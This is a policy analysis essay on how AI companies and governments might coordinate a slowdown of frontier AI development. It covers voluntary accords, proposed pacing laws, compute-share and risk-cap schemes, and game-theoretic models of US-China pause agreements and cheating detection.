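The Accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". Its 308 words set no deadlines or penalties, but they say that the measures "may make sense to codify into laws and regulations". AI Central thinks this line is the Accord's real value to the signatories, because they would already comply with rules that smaller developers would have to spend money to meet. Small developers have a fair reason to worry about that expense, but an auditor and a committee cost very little compared with training a frontier model.

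The deadlines came on 3 December, after officials met the companies. The White House statement, quoted by the broadcaster CNA (2026), uses firmer wording for some steps than for others.

| Deadline | Step | Strength of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | "Agreed" |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for monitoring alignment and keeping models out of systems they should not enter | "Agreed" |
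| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place | "Committed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | "Will aim to" |

The auditor would probably help a coordinated slowdown most. If all six companies have an auditor by January, they could later ask those auditors to check whether a training run had stopped, without negotiating access from scratch. The board committee would give the auditor someone to report to besides the chief executive. But a company starting from nothing on 3 December had only four weeks, which is long enough to sign a contract with an auditor but too short for the auditor to inspect much.

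None of these steps limits how fast a company develops its models, so a company could meet every deadline and still double its pace. Better controls might even speed up development, since a company that trusts its monitoring can let more agents work with less supervision. To turn the Accord into a pacing agreement, the companies would have to add a limit, a trigger and a duty to tell each other when one of them reached it.

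The government also has some power to punish companies under existing law. AI Central reports that the FTC is investigating how OpenAI, Anthropic and others contained their agents and what they disclosed, and that it plans to compel testimony from executives and from METR. The FTC can act against companies that deceive their customers, and it has long used this power against firms that broke their own privacy promises. It might be able to enforce a clearly worded public promise to slow down in the same way, though that gives company lawyers another reason to keep such promises vague.

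### What a pacing law could require

Amodei's November essay asks Congress for a law covering companies whose models are at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises its five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks when they begin training a new frontier model and when they begin using it internally, as well as before release. They also disclose serious incidents.
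2. A government agency, or a third party it licenses, tests and audits the models. If a model poses an unacceptable risk to society, the authorities can block its training, internal use or release under a clear procedure.
3. Companies admit embedded evaluators.
4. Companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
5. Models that reach a set level of capability must meet matching standards of safety and security, or the authorities can stop their training or deployment.

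The second and fifth principles would help a coordinated slowdown most. They would bind companies that never signed an agreement, and they could stop work before release. Amodei also wants the law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and to leave companies liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz supports both conditions but complains that the essay doesn't explain how the tests and audits would be enforced.

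The AI Futures Project gives more detail on how to enforce its proposal for dividing up computing power. Auditors inside each company would check how much went to customers, safety research and capability research. They would not have to judge whether a project was about safety, because the company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from its safety share. A company that used that share to improve its models would be paying for results that its competitors could also use. The safety share would start at about 5 percent and rise to 25 percent once the publication rules worked.

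In the long term, the group would prefer a cap on risk. Several outside assessors would estimate the chance that each company causes an existential catastrophe, and the government would require a weighted average of their estimates to stay below, for example, 1 percent a month. The group admits this is enormously high, since US aviation rules allow a 1-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

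A monthly cap also allows more total risk the longer development takes. Three companies that each ran a 1 percent risk every month would together have a 42 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within 18 months, and a 60 percent chance within 30. A regulator would therefore have to lower the cap as the slowdown went on, or limit the total risk.

OpenAI's proposal for capability thresholds, published the same day as Amodei's essay, also asks developers to set common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) quotes the company as saying it "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. OpenAI did not say how the limits would be enforced or what role governments would play.

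| Proposal | Who decides | What it limits | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Each company | Nothing | Voluntary |
| Amodei's five principles | A government agency | Models that fail tests or lack matching safeguards | Orders to stop training, use or release |
| AI Futures Project, compute shares | The government | Computing power for capability research | Auditors, published code, harsh penalties |
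| AI Futures Project, risk cap | Outside assessors | Each company's estimated risk | A legal maximum |
| OpenAI's thresholds | Not settled | How far AI exceeds people | Not settled |
| Casar and Sanders's bill | Congress | Superintelligent AI | A permanent ban |

The compute shares seem the easiest to enforce fairly because they apply the same percentages to everyone, but they would slow a careful company as much as a reckless one. A government could more easily misuse a risk cap to punish a company it disliked, as the AI Futures Project acknowledges, because nobody can prove that an assessor's judgement was biased. Amodei's principles fall somewhere between the two, and how fairly they were enforced would depend largely on the agency's independence.

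### The administration and Congress

The Trump administration opposes slowing down. Within three days of Amodei's September essay, Trump called fear of AI a "hoax", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. He also asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". But the administration also sponsored the Accord and agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, so it accepts some safety measures that don't slow development.

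Legislation has largely stalled under the Republican majority. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that this could change in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. They could then pass a bill, but overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for Amodei's outline outside Anthropic, and in early December there was no public sign of a bill based on it.

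Casar and Sanders's bill to ban superintelligent AI goes much further than the companies want. Amodei supports three narrower bills, which Mowshowitz names as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. They are meant to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and would not slow any US company. Mowshowitz lists them under the annual defence bill, which Congress usually passes in December, so they may have a better chance of passing than separate legislation. Any bill Congress has not passed by early January lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it.

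The AI Futures Project thinks the government could already require US companies to slow down, with almost no preparation. A reader commented on its post that no law lets anyone do this. The reader is probably right about ordinary regulation, since no federal statute limits training runs or divides up a company's computing power. The group says some of its proposals may need Congress to act. A president could try emergency powers, but a company that objected would sue.

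*On Restraining AI Development for the Sake of Safety* argues that political will might change dramatically as AI begins to transform the world, and that domestic regulation has better prospects than international restraint. If support does grow quickly, companies and officials may have only weeks to write a law after a serious incident, so they should draft one while it still looks unlikely to pass.

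### The developers an agreement would miss

If the leading companies slowed down, others could catch up. How long that would take depends on how far behind they are and how much the leaders slow. The table assumes that an outsider keeps developing at the leaders' old speed and learns nothing from them.

| Outsider's lag | Leaders stop | Leaders go at half speed | Leaders go at 80% of full speed |
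|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 15 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 30 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 24 months | 60 months |

**US companies that decline** would probably catch up first, because they are closest behind. If a company that refused to sign were three months behind, a six-week halt would use up about half of the others' lead. Google was clearly not slowing down when Anthropic announced its delay. The day before, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

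A federal law would close this gap fairly well, because it could apply to every company in the country that reached a given level. The Accord does not close it. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei welcomed the Accord but warned that even one company abandoning its voluntary commitments would put the public at risk.

**Chinese developers** are further behind. Amodei says US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of them, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The AI Futures Project puts the lead at 4 to 8 months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if US companies halted, because much of China's progress comes from copying them, including through distillation (training a model on another model's answers).

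Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, shows how copying stretches a lead of six months to a year. In his model, a follower's own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month, and copying closes a fixed share of whatever gap is left. When the leader stops, copying helps less and less as the gap shrinks, and the follower has to cover the rest by itself. The time it needs is

T = ln(1 + δG/a)/δ,

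where G is the gap at the start, δ is the share that copying closes each month, and a is the speed of the follower's own research. For a follower six months behind to need twelve months, about 80 percent of its progress must have come from copying. Gan gets this percentage from the model, and nobody has measured it directly.

By the same formula, a US rival would catch up with a halted leader much sooner. If the rival were three months behind and owed only 20 percent of its progress to copying, it would catch up in about 3.3 months.

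**Open-weight models** are the hardest for a law to control because their developers publish the weights. Anyone can download and modify them, and no government can take them back. The strongest open-weight models now come mostly from Chinese companies, so they trail the frontier by at least about as much as Chinese models do. If the leading companies halted for a year, people might then be able to download a model as capable as the best one those companies had when they stopped, and remove its safeguards.

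A US law could require tests before an American company published a model's weights, but it could not stop a Chinese company from publishing weights abroad. The leading companies would therefore have to spend part of any slowdown preparing for others to have the same abilities, for example by using their own models to find and repair flaws in widely used software.

### Why a pause becomes less reliable with time

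A pause that also bound China would provide more time, but Gan argues that such an agreement could work only for a limited time. In his scenario, two countries stop improving their models but continue safety research and keep installing chips, doubling their computing power every six months. Gan assumes that quadrupling computing power only doubles the speed of research, so each country's research capacity doubles every year.

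The distance to the frontier stays the same during the pause, but a country that cheats can cover it faster and faster. The table shows how long a follower that starts six months behind would take to reach the point where the leader stopped.

| When the follower starts cheating | Time to catch up |
|---|---|
| Start of the pause | 12 months |
| After 12 months | 8.61 months |
| After 24 months | 5.74 months |

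Inspections that take ten months to discover cheating would be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later, when the follower would overtake the leader before anyone noticed.

Faster inspections cost more, and both countries must still prefer paying for them to racing. In Gan's example each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if nobody finds out in time, and 1 if its rival discovers the cheating and restarts. If inspectors find cheating at an average rate of m times a month, and the rival has w months in which to respond, the chance of being caught in time is 1 − e^(−mw). Cheating does not pay when

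m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1)/(2.5 − 1)]/w = 0.383/w.

Each country gains 1.5 from the agreement, and Gan sets the cost of inspections at 27 times m, so neither will accept an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if w is at least 6.89 months. After 18.9 months of pause, the follower's catch-up time, which sets w, falls below 6.89 months and the agreement can no longer hold.

If both countries also commit to the same verified safety research, the agreement can last until month 25.5. Halving the cost of inspections extends it to month 31.8, close to the end of the 36-month pause that Gan assumes. Doubling the cost makes an agreement impossible from the first day.

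These dates depend on payoffs that Gan made up to illustrate the model. He says he had no evidence for two of the most important values, what a country gains from survival and what it gains from strategic control. He also assumes that the leader would have to cheat for 12 months to gain a decisive advantage, however much its computing power grew. If that time also shrank, the agreement would fail sooner.

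The agreement might also protect the countries less than it seems to. At the start, inspections just strict enough to make cheating unprofitable would have only a 32 percent chance of catching a cheater in time. They would deter a government that decides as the model assumes, but one that cheated anyway would have a 68 percent chance of success. Cutting that chance to 10 percent would take about 0.19 findings a month, more than three times the rate either country would pay for.

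The model also assumes that a country gains a decisive advantage by overtaking the frozen frontier. In one simulation, the follower cheats from the start and the leader waits the full 36 months, but the leader still finishes first, in month 39.6. This is because the follower has nobody to copy once it is ahead, and its own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's speed. How soon the follower overtakes therefore matters a lot if a government could use a brief lead, perhaps for a cyberattack, and much less if only the final result counts.

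The AI Futures Project's long-term plan has the United States and China pausing for five years, from 2035 to 2040, more than three times as long as Gan's basic example allows. The countries could pause for longer than in that example if they limited new chips as well as research. The AI Futures Project has a related concern that unused chips could lead to very fast progress if the agreement collapsed.

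US companies that paused together would have less time than countries would, because the companies are more alike. In the model, a follower six months behind with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. With the same payoffs and costs, that is too short for an agreement even on the first day. But evaluators already work inside some of the companies, and they could notice cheating sooner and more cheaply than foreign inspectors could under an agreement between countries.

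### Whether a slowdown would help China

Trump argues for lighter rules, citing the danger that China will catch up. Amodei accepts part of this argument, and one of his reasons for rejecting a pause is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Any delay by the United States does reduce its lead, and the disagreement is over how much of that lead it can safely give up.

Gan's model suggests that the United States could get most of the benefit of a joint pause with China by pausing alone. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race, 27 percent if both pause for 12 months, and 29 percent if only the United States does. These figures assume that the first country to finish can also end the danger from the other's AI. Without that assumption, the chance is 79 percent even if both countries pause for two years, because the country that is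 behind continues its less careful development afterwards.

How far the United States could slow without being overtaken depends on how fast Chinese research would be without American work to copy. In Gan's model, the follower's own research is so slow that the leader could cut research from 50 percent of its computing power to about 0.9 percent and still stay ahead. The AI Futures Project's plan, which leaves 5 percent for capability research, would be well above that minimum. But in the same model, the minimum rises to 12.5 percent if China's own research runs at half the US speed, and 5 percent is enough only if it runs at less than about a third of the US speed.

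The AI Futures Project would rather slow development late, when AI is most dangerous and also most useful for safety research. Gan finds that when the follower keeps racing, two rules that slow development late, a monthly risk cap and a ban on using recent models for research, reduce the leader's risk but raise the world's, because they slow the leader just when the follower can catch up. Reserving a minimum share of computing power for other uses spreads the delay more evenly. A government that expects China to race should probably prefer this rule, even though it slows development at stages when it is less dangerous.

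The AI Futures Project also argues that racing does not protect the US lead while security is weak. If Chinese spies can steal a model soon after a US company finishes it, faster progress helps both countries. Companies that slowed down to improve their security might end up further ahead when it mattered most. If China came close to overtaking the United States, and someone noticed in time, the United States could speed up again.

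Amodei asks the government to preserve the lead by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cutting off remote access from China to data centres. He also wants stronger protection against theft and distillation. These measures would allow a longer slowdown, but companies cannot impose most of them without the government.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argued in November 2025 that the United States had ten times China's computing power, which gave it a lead of one to two years. It described China's strategy as "fast follow", in which China accepts being somewhat behind on models while trying to lead in using them, for example in robots and drones. The argument was a good answer to people who feared ordinary safety rules, which delay companies little, but it is a weaker defence of a year-long halt, which could use up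 much of the lead.

China might also slow down. The New Indian Express describes a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which a leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. The laggard stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful to itself, but cutting its chip supply does not make it stop. If the model is right, showing Chinese officials the evidence from incidents such as the Hugging Face attack could do more for a joint slowdown than export controls. The hotline could carry some of that evidence, though the Chinese government would have to believe it was not a trick to hold China back.

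Amodei's September essay proposed four levels of cooperation with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One of the higher levels is a speed limit on self-improvement, which he compared to the SALT agreements that limited American and Soviet missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. It points to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but left out underground tests, which other countries could not reliably detect. Counting large groups of chips is easier than measuring the speed of research, so a first agreement with China would probably have to limit the chips.
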